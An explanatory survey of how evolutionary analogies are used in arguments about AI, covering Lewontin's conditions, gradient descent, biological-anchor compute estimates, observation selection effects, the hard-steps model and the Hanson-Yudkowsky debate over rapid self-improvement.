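# Evolutionary analogies for AI development and where they break down

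## Evolution, culture and machine learning described in the same terms

Evolutionary analogies compare the process that produced human intelligence with the way engineers now build artificial intelligence. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain. People then developed farming, writing, science and industry in roughly the last 12,000 years, while their genes changed comparatively little. Writers on AI draw three conclusions from this history: that human-level AI is possible, since an unguided process has already produced human-level intelligence; that AI will at some point improve very fast, as human societies did; and that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. The comparison is also used in separate arguments about the goals AI systems will have. *Evolution*, an entry in a wiki on AI risk, gives the example that people came to value tasty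 food and curiosity, although selection favoured those who left descendants.

The idea is almost as old as Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler compared the lever with the machinery of the steamship Great Eastern, and contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machines with the slow progress of animals and plants. He proposed that machines are selected by their usefulness to people, much as living things are by natural selection, so that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Although people still had to build every machine, Butler expected machines to become self-regulating and, in time, supreme, and he ended by calling for all of them to be destroyed.

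Butler's letter is the first extended statement of the idea, though the comparison itself is slightly older. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of thought about self-reproducing machines, traces it to the American botanist Asa Gray, who in July 1860 likened natural selection to the way boat-builders vary old designs and keep the best for each use. Scholars still disagree on whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

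### Natural selection

Whether machines can evolve in more than a figurative sense depends on what natural selection requires. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave a short answer in 1970, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. It has three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies, physiology or behaviour (variation).
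2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (selection).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance).

When Lewontin restated the conditions in 1978, he required offspring to inherit their parents' traits rather than their parents' fitness, a change that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out. Fitness here means the number of descendants that a type tends to leave in a given environment, not its strength or merit.

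A small calculation gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that organisms reproduce by copying themselves and come in two types, A and B. An A leaves 1.1 offspring on average and a B leaves 1.0. At the start A makes up 1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99. The standard model, as LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives it, multiplies that ratio by the ratio of the two fitnesses in every generation:

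ratio of A to B after t generations = (1/99) × (1.1/1.0)^t

After 25 generations, A makes up about 10% of the population, and after 50 it makes up more than half. After 100 generations, the multiplier is about 13,800, the ratio of A to B is 139 to 1, and A makes up 99.3% of the population. The number of Bs never falls, because each B replaces itself exactly, so B's share shrinks only because A grows.

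A variant with a smaller advantage takes longer to spread. With fitnesses of 1.01 and 1.00, it takes 924 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, according to the University of British Columbia's *One-Locus Selection Models*. For humans, at 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years. The length of a generation matters just as much. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a relative of HIV that had a generation time of about one day. Researchers gave the macaque an antiretroviral drug in week 12 of the infection. A resistance mutation was undetectable in week 13, but the entire virus population carried it by week 20.

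The calculation leaves out where type A came from. Selection sorts variants that already exist. In organisms, new variants arise through mutation and the reshuffling of genes, regardless of what would be useful. A complex organ such as the eye therefore takes a great many rounds of variation and selection to evolve, each keeping a slight improvement on the last.

Lewontin's conditions are a good working test, but they have exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several. A population can meet all three conditions without evolving if selection holds its variants in a stable balance. A population can also evolve when two variants leave the same average number of offspring, if one of them breeds twice as fast. More important for the comparison with AI, the conditions do not refer to DNA or even to life. Philosophers therefore call natural selection "substrate-neutral",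 and Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that Darwin himself extended it to languages.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in numbers representing an image or a passage of text and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The review article *Deep learning* compares the parameters to knobs and puts their typical number in 2015 at hundreds of millions. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion.

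The parameters start with random values, so the output is useless at first. Training improves them by gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, by which it multiplies its input. If w is 2 and the training example pairs the input 3 with the correct answer 12, the network outputs 6. Engineers often measure the error as the square of the difference, which here is 36. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w as −36, so raising w will lower the error. The training program moves w against the slope by a small fraction of the slope's size, say one hundredth, which makes w 2.36. The output rises to 7.08, the error drops to about 24, and the program takes another step.

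In a real network, the program computes a slope for every parameter at once (the full list of slopes is the gradient), changes all the parameters slightly, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Unlike the evolution of the two types of organism above, training involves one network rather than a population, and no variant dies out. A calculation determines the direction of each change, whereas organisms depend on blind trial. Some theorists still class training as a kind of selection because the two processes are formally linked.

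A training run produces one set of parameter values, which together with the code that runs it forms a model. Laboratories usually build a language model in two phases. They first train the network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Then, in post-training, they refine it on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks that a program can check. Gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

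To get a better model, researchers change the network's design, the data, the training method or the amount of computation. They test many changes on small models, keep those that help, and then start a large training run that may last weeks or months. A large run often begins from random parameter values, so the new model may inherit no parameters from the old one, though laboratories also continue training from existing parameters. The code, the data and the engineers' experience carry over. In many cases, engineers also train the new model on text that an older model wrote, which they call distillation when the aim is to transfer the older model's abilities.

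### How people learn from one another

A child receives genes once, from two parents, but acquires language, skills and beliefs over many years and from many people. Researchers who study cultural evolution call transmission vertical when it runs from parent to child, oblique when it comes from another member of an older generation, and horizontal when it runs between members of the same generation. Strictly vertical inheritance produces a family tree whose branches stay separate. Boudry and Friederich explain that culture also passes between branches, as when companies borrow ideas from their competitors. The difference from biology is one of degree, since bacteria also commonly pass genes horizontally.

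Culture also passes on what people have learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. A smith who finds a better way to harden steel can teach it to an apprentice but cannot pass it on genetically. The apprentice may improve the method and teach it in turn. Over generations this produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge and skill beyond what any one person could invent. People can also choose whom to copy and work deliberately on a known problem, neither of which has a counterpart in random mutation.

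### Outer and inner loops

Much of the debate about AI and evolution also uses the terms "inner" and "outer" for cases in which one process of improvement produces another. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), explains them with a program that plays the video game Pac-Man. The inner algorithm plays the game, taking in the pixels on the screen and putting out moves. The outer algorithm is the learning procedure, which edits the inner algorithm so that it tends to score better. In humans, the inner algorithm is the one the brain runs, and the outer algorithm is natural selection, which edits the brain through the genome.

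An outer loop is slow because each of its rounds contains a stretch of the inner process. In evolution, an animal has to live before selection can act on how well it did. The inner loop may itself be a form of learning, as it is in people. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts a talk at Cambridge in about 1867 in which Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined both loops in one machine. Bands between the machine's wheels would tighten whenever the wheels turned together, so the machine would learn by association. If it could also build others like itself, with slight accidental differences, those best able to supply themselves with fuel would run longest, and natural selection would follow.

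The loops can nest more than two deep, so a process may be the inner loop of one pair and the outer loop of the next. Evolution shaped people, people write training programs, training programs shape networks, and a network in use processes the text a person gives it. Byrnes emphasizes a difference at the innermost level. A person's brain keeps changing while they think about a problem or hold a conversation, whereas the parameters of a language model such as GPT-3 stay fixed once training ends. Information from a conversation is lost to the model afterwards unless someone stores the text and supplies it again.

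### Three ways to map evolution onto AI

With these terms in place it becomes possible to separate three comparisons that often pass under the single name of "the evolution analogy".

| | Training-run mapping | Research-field mapping | Population mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the place of evolution | Gradient descent in a training run | Researchers who try designs and keep those that work | Natural selection itself |
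| In the place of the genome | The model's parameters | The code and the training recipe | Anything that gets copied from system to system |
| In the place of the organism | The trained model | The trained model | Each AI system in use |
| In the place of learning within a life | What the model works out while in use | The training run | Whatever a system learns between one copying and the next |

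The training-run mapping treats evolution as one long run and the brain as the model that came out of it. Byrnes gives it a strict definition. An automated search finds the inner algorithm; the search does the real design work, so that the engineers cannot say how the result functions; and the inner algorithm alone is the intelligent system, with no need for the search to keep running. Most predictions of a sudden jump rest on this mapping. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, summarises the reasoning in order to oppose it: evolution built a human learning process far faster than itself, so gradient descent will likewise build something inside an AI that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can put them in. (The "sharp left turn" is the researcher Nate Soares's name for a sudden, general gain in ability during which earlier safety training stops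 working.)

In the research-field mapping, models are the organisms and AI research as a whole plays the role of evolution. Gray's boats and Butler's clocks and watches fit this pattern. Byrnes prefers a related mapping in which the genome corresponds to the programmers' code, a human lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained model. However, he denies that evolution has any part in it, because engineers have taken over its role, and he calls the result "intelligent design, not evolution". He cites the history of the field, in which people invented and understood every prominent learning algorithm and automated search at most adjusted a few settings.

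The population mapping is closer to a literal claim than an analogy, because its proponents hold that AI systems themselves meet Lewontin's conditions. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued this in 2023. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarize his case, there are many AI systems, they will differ in fitness, and people or other systems will keep and copy some of their features more than others. Boudry and Friederich accept that this satisfies the minimal definition, but reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian.

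The same fact about human history can have different implications under different mappings. For example, people learn far faster than their genes change. Under the training-run mapping, this suggests that a finished model, or something inside it, may come to improve faster than training could improve it, which would be a new event. Under the research-field mapping, the fast learner corresponds to the training run, which laboratories have used for decades, and the open question is how quickly researchers can improve the recipe. Under the population mapping, the fact matters less than how long it takes to copy a system and who decides which systems get copied. Switching between the training-run and research-field mappings has fairly little effect on the argument that human-level AI is possible, because that argument requires only that some search succeeded. The switch affects forecasts of speed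 much more, because they depend on which process is slow and which is fast.

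## The argument that engineers can match what blind evolution achieved

Forecasters have long used evolution to argue that engineers can build human-level AI. They reason that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and sooner. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made an early version of this argument in 1976 and compared it to flight. Long before people built aircraft, birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

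### The premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of the idea that AI could far outgrow human intelligence, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce AI of that level before long.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive before long unless something stops people from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries". In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

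A critic can accept the first premise but reject the second by arguing that evolution relied on something engineers lack, whether a nonphysical process, a history too complex to repeat, or enormous luck. Chalmers responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The second premise is then hard to deny, because it concerns only processes that a machine could in principle copy. The doubt about luck now applies to the first premise, which is false if human intelligence was a freak event. Some critics remain unpersuaded by either premise. The *Introduction* to a collection of replies reports that the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky does not think the evolutionary argument gives us reason to expect AI soon.

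In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of this argument. Both start from the premise that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that it would develop on most planets with life. The argument from problem difficulty is that a problem blind search can solve is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers repeat the search itself by running variation and selection on computers fast enough to compress Earth's history into a human timescale.

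This argument depends on how engineers compare with evolution, and evolutionary history cannot settle that, so evidence of engineers' skill has to come from elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with enough faith in engineers does not need the evolutionary argument, since such engineers could solve problems that evolution never could. Other technologies provide some support. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people achieved but that were hard for evolution. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it explores only small changes to what already exists, whereas people can plan and use theory. He therefore treats evolution's success as an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, and allows that engineers' advantage may vary from problem to problem.

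### Evolution's computation in numbers

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires an estimate of the computation involved. The usual method multiplies the number of neurons or nervous systems alive at one time by the operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared. An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

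Shulman and Bostrom start the clock with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers with electric power do not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They count neurons because an engineer would have to simulate a brain growing, learning and acting in order to judge how intelligent it was. Their estimate has three parts:

- **Neurons.** About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. At 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly and a deliberately high average, they have 10^24 neurons between them. Adding all other animals raises the total to perhaps 10^25.
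- **Operations per neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron uses about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model uses 1.2 million, and the most detailed models about 10^10. Models that treat whole groups of neurons together may need only about one operation per neuron.
- **Time.** The simulation covers a billion years and must finish in one year, so it runs a billion times faster than life did.

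Multiplying these gives between 10^34 and 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year. (The printed range starts at 10^31, a thousand times lower than the product of the inputs.) The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century of growth at that pace would raise 10^16 to roughly 10^31.

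Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report that forecasts AI from "biological anchors". According to a summary by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at an average moment, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny roundworm. Her median estimate of the total computation since the first neurons is about 10^41 operations. Over a billion years, that averages a few thousand operations per second for each animal.

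Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's rate by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's. It runs from about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51, and Cotra's median falls just below that range. Most of the spread comes from the computation needed to simulate a neuron, which ranges over ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The number of neurons is less uncertain. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) estimated 10^23 to 10^24 for the whole planet, which is 10 to 100 times fewer than the 2012 figure.

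No training run has come near these totals. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. Published estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10^26, among the highest for any model up to that date. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 estimate.

An engineer might not need to match the total, however, because evolution was not a search for intelligence. Large brains use energy and take time to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much selection went into other contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could avoid such waste and reduce the total by many orders of magnitude, but they cannot say whether by 5, 10 or 25. Gradient descent, which does not depend on blind trial,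 may lower it further.

Other corrections raise the figure. Both estimates count only what happens inside nervous systems, but a computer would also have to simulate, in some form, the physical world in which animals evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects proposals for including the whole Earth, which range from 10^45 operations, based on thermodynamics, to 10^60 for simulating every molecule. Shulman and Bostrom think this realism is unnecessary, because an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Even so, they doubt that savings will reduce the total enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed, and they put more weight on problem difficulty.

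### How the 2020 forecast has fared

Cotra made six guesses at the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Only one is based on evolution. Three others concern a neural network with roughly the processing power of a human brain, and they differ in the "horizon", which is how much experience the network needs to show whether a change has helped.

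| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

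She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low. She then projected how quickly computers would become cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve, and got a median date of about 2050.

That date now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from early 2026, finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate is 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains. "Effective" computation (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, a gap that compounds to more than 200-fold over five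 years. Putting the newer rates into a 2023 revision of the model moves its median for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the most plausible brain-sized network hardly changes the result. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) notes the evolution anchor's low weight but finds it especially forceful, because a full rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. That chance is high only if Earth was a typical planet.

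### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypothetical universes. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Civilizations in both universes would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet, because planets where it failed to do so have no observers. Because of this observation selection effect, the existence of intelligence on Earth may be very weak evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

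Shulman illustrates the problem using the sonar of bats and dolphins as an example. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would most likely live in a world without it, so its existence is good evidence that evolving it is not that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because nobody could have found themselves in a world without it.

People disagree about how much to conclude from one's own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people come into existence, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand do, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of them learns that their room is among the first ten and has to judge how the coin landed.

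Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in a group called the reference class. If the coin lands heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it lands tails, only 1% of people are. Someone who learns they are in one of those rooms should therefore consider heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before anyone learns a room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the room number then favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

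The two rules give very different results when applied to evolution. If the reference class is evolved civilizations, self-sampling doesn't change the odds between the two universes, since all such civilizations find that intelligence evolved. Self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by 10^1000, the ratio of civilizations in the two universes. Biological evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would reduce this factor only to 10^976.

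Under self-indication, a hypothesis must still fit what people observe, so the rule does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Evolution on Earth took billions of years, and no aliens have visibly arrived. Both facts are evidence against intelligence evolving quickly everywhere, but neither comes close to supporting the hypothesis that it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. However, anyone who accepts self-indication and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A rule that reaches such conclusions almost regardless of the evidence is a weak basis for a forecast. Shulman and Bostrom go on to examine what can be inferred from biology under self-sampling.

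Luck also affects the numerical version of the argument. If evolution succeeded on only one planet in a million, an engineer should expect to rerun it about a million times, which would raise the compute required by six orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a correction of up to this size, from Ege Erdil, which raises Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47. If the odds were one in 10^1000, no feasible amount of computing would be enough.

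### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in the observers' own ancestors. It gives no reason to expect similar abilities on other branches of the evolutionary tree, so when an ability has evolved separately on several branches, that is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve.

People and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The lines leading to people and crows separated about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to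 apes in tool use and sense of number. Evolution thus went from simple worms to complex learning more than once, so the path between them probably did not require an extremely improbable step.

The evidence is weaker at either end of this stretch. All these animals inherited neurons from their common ancestor, along with any less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lines with very different designs, but all use proteins that the common ancestor already had. If the early nervous system was a lucky accident, all these animals benefited from the same accident. At the other end, only the human line has reached human-level intelligence, so the step from crow to human could still be very hard. Humans may also have prevented other species from reaching that level by driving their closest relatives to extinction and taking over the way of life that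 such a species would need.

A crow's brain may also work too differently from ours to matter. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which can beat any human at chess but uses methods that do not extend to much else. An octopus or a crow may likewise have a kind of intelligence that evolution could not have scaled up.

### The timing of life's major steps

Intelligence appeared late on Earth. By the figures Shulman and Bostrom use, the planet can support life for about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that Earth is one of the few lucky exceptions. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, it should have appeared earlier here. If it usually took about as long as it did here, it would be a coincidence that a biological process takes about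 as long as a star lasts.

His model describes this luck as a series of "hard steps". Each must happen before the next can, and each would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. Candidates include the origin of life, sex and intelligence itself. The economist Robin Hanson compared them to locks that a person must pick by trial and error within an hour, when the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the rare people who open all of them in time, the average time for each lock is about the same, because anyone who spent long on one of them ran out of time. The record of a success therefore shows little about how hard each lock was, but it does give some evidence of how many there were.

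The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows in proportion to t^n. Earth finished after about 80% of its habitable period, and the share of successful planets that finish at least that early is:

share = (4.4/5.5)^n = 0.8^n

The share is 80% with one hard step, 51% with three, 21% with seven, and about 1% with twenty. The timing therefore fits a handful of hard steps much better than dozens, and Shulman estimates that there were probably between zero and seven.

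Hard steps in the model also tend to be far apart in time, so it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the roughly 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. AI engineers can skip some of the early steps because they already have computers and do not need to evolve cells. But if an early hard step was in the design of nervous systems, they might have to solve that problem themselves.

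The calculation can miss some kinds of luck. Suppose that early animals on most planets quickly evolved a nervous system that could never lead to human intelligence, and that these animals filled every available niche. Those planets would be stuck, but the timing of evolution on the successful planets would not reveal it. Shulman and Bostrom also consider mass extinctions, which could undo a step and force evolution to repeat it. They find that plausible extinction rates change the result only modestly.

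In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues pose a more basic challenge by proposing that there may have been no hard steps at all. Earth's surface became suitable for complex life in stages, for example as oxygen accumulated, and each innovation may have followed once conditions allowed it. Innovations that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lines going extinct or the first success shutting out later ones. If they are right, people arrived late because the planet was slow to become habitable for them, so their lateness does not support Carter's inference that luck was needed. The proposal is only an alternative explanation of a single history, but it weakens one of the main reasons to think that intelligence is hard to evolve.

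Shulman and Bostrom draw a moderate conclusion from the biological evidence. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while the self-sampling assumption gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. Intelligence may still have required extreme luck, but the evolutionary record leaves fewer steps where that luck could have occurred.

### Difficulty and speed

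Even if every premise holds, the argument only puts an upper limit on how hard it is to build human-level AI. Chalmers separates this from the later claims that AI will soon exceed human intelligence and that it will then go far beyond it. Evolution's success supports neither claim. The claim that each faster learner outpaces the process that made it is also a separate argument.

For the first claim, Chalmers relies on AI coming from a method that people can easily improve. Human reproduction is not such a method, because although it reliably produces human-level intelligence, practice at it does not produce cleverer children. The second claim requires that a more intelligent system also be correspondingly better at designing its successor. He notes that returns may diminish instead, with a 10% gain in one generation leading to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving,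 intelligence would level off about 21% above the starting point.

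## The argument that each faster learner outruns the process that made it

Forecasts of a sudden rise in AI ability often start from the order in which learners appeared on Earth. Natural selection produced brains, and human brains then produced language, writing and science. Each new process produced complex designs far faster than the one that made it. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would come next, and that this step would be larger than the earlier ones. He was debating Robin Hanson, the economist who compared hard steps to locks, in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

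### Optimizers and what they produce

Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human thought as examples of optimization, by which he means finding rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Randomly rearranging a car's parts, for instance, would almost never produce something that could travel. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), he distinguishes the thing designed, such as a cat or a machine, from the procedure that designs it. A cat is much more complicated than the process of mutation and selection that produced it.

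For most of history, animal brains achieved little as designers. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. Human brains can produce a huge range of designs, which accumulate through language and writing. Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He finds the gap unsurprising because selection started by accident, whereas the brain is the result of millions of years of selection.

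Natural selection and the human brain hardly changed during all this. Genes rarely alter how selection works, though the invention of cells, DNA and sex did. People do science with brains that have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls an unchanging layer like this a "protected" level. Writing and science change how the brain works only a little. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, did not start thinking that way as a result. Yudkowsky compares history to a search that jumps from island to island. Although "the jumper doesn't change its legs", the search speeds up because good islands tend to lie near better ones.

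An AI that fully understood its own code could change how it learns. To see the difference this could make, suppose that engineers of constant ability improve a program each month by a tenth of its original quality. After two years it is 3.4 times as good. If the program does the engineering itself, at a speed proportional to its quality, it is 11 times as good after two years. If each doubling of its quality makes it work four times as fast, the formula gives infinite quality after ten months, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to stop the growth.

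As in Chalmers's argument, the outcome depends on how much extra design ability each improvement brings. Yudkowsky accepts that a weak AI would make no progress in improving itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also considers the objection that each improvement might take exponentially more work. He answers that natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant force and did not seem to need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. He describes all this as "mere analogic reasoning", useful at best for qualitative predictions.

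Yudkowsky put the same idea into a dialogue, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), in which two beings who have watched the universe so far, but have never met an intelligence, discuss early humans. The skeptic supposes that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, thinks a hand axe is unimpressive compared with a dividing cell, and asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. The believer guesses that a billion years later, brains may be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade, which is still far too cautious.

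The dialogue is persuasive only in showing that a long record of slow change would have misled anyone forecasting what people would do. One commenter objected that this makes radical change possible but not probable. In replies that are evidently his, Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy proves nothing. He wanted it to counter the feeling that such a change is too absurd to consider, and says he chose it using knowledge that the analogy itself does not contain.

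### Hanson's record of economic growth

Hanson measured history by population and resource use, and found three large accelerations, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If the next transition speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

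So both men took seriously the possibility of growth far faster than anything in history. Yudkowsky objected to using the same forecast for every possible invention. If the next one was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years, but a month would be far too fast. For an AI that rewrites itself, he thought a month was too slow. Hanson answered that his figure was an overall estimate, made without knowing which invention would come next.

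He also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the designing process matter most, he reasoned, the greatest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. The historical record fits this prediction poorly. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought perhaps two of them changed how selection works. In the human record, farming and industry raised the growth rate about as much as the arrival of humans did, though neither involved a new kind of brain.

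Hanson doubted that writing or scientific thinking caused the later accelerations. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help with crops. Scientific thinking had arisen at many times and places without being particularly useful. He thought farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that networks of specialists led to industry, and that they could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

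On this view, a society's power comes from know-how that many people build up and share, and one brilliant group adds only a little. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, email and video conferencing. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

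He thought copying would also limit any one group's lead. Early forms of life seem to have eliminated all their rivals, but the first farmers and industrialists gained a smaller advantage, largely because others could learn what they knew. A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* used the same point to explain why chimpanzees fell behind. Useful genes do not pass easily between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire whatever had improved the human brain, whereas human societies can imitate each other. The chimpanzee comparison therefore applies to a leading AI project and its competitors only if something prevents the competitors from copying it.

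Yudkowsky replied that population does not measure progress in design. A new type of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better can replace the old type and leave fewer wolves in total. He agreed that farming was important, but said it mattered because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many brains and produced the surpluses that fed specialists. He argued that changes to the process of selection are rare in the fossil record because a mutation that would speed up evolution spreads only if it also helps its carriers within a generation or two. Their rarity therefore doesn't show that they are weak, and he told Hanson to "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion". He said that too little of what Engelbart's team produced improved its ability to invent, since a mouse does not improve the brain of the person using it.

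Hanson objected, asking why anyone should expect a future change to the designing process to cause an acceleration if past accelerations did not come from such changes. The question is fair, because Yudkowsky explains the speed of progress by how many good designs lie close to the current one, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the search uses them. Nobody has measured any of these over the history of life, so his theory can fit almost any record. Hanson's method gives a number, but it extrapolates from very few transitions, and he was uncertain which innovations would bring which growth rates.

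### The difference between chimpanzees and humans

A second argument concerns recent human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, and their brains have broadly the same parts, though a human brain is three to four times as large. Chimpanzees use simple tools, while people have travelled to the Moon. If a modest biological change could have such a large effect, a modest improvement in an AI system might too.

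The skeptic in *Surprised by Brains* expects chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with humans, to be 95% as good at exchanging ideas. The believer isn't sure exactly why they are not, but offers several possible reasons. A slightly better learner may build on what it learns while growing up, so that its advantage compounds. Slightly better abstractions may allow much longer jumps through the space of designs. Or a mind may be like a flying machine, which cannot fly until the last missing part is in place.

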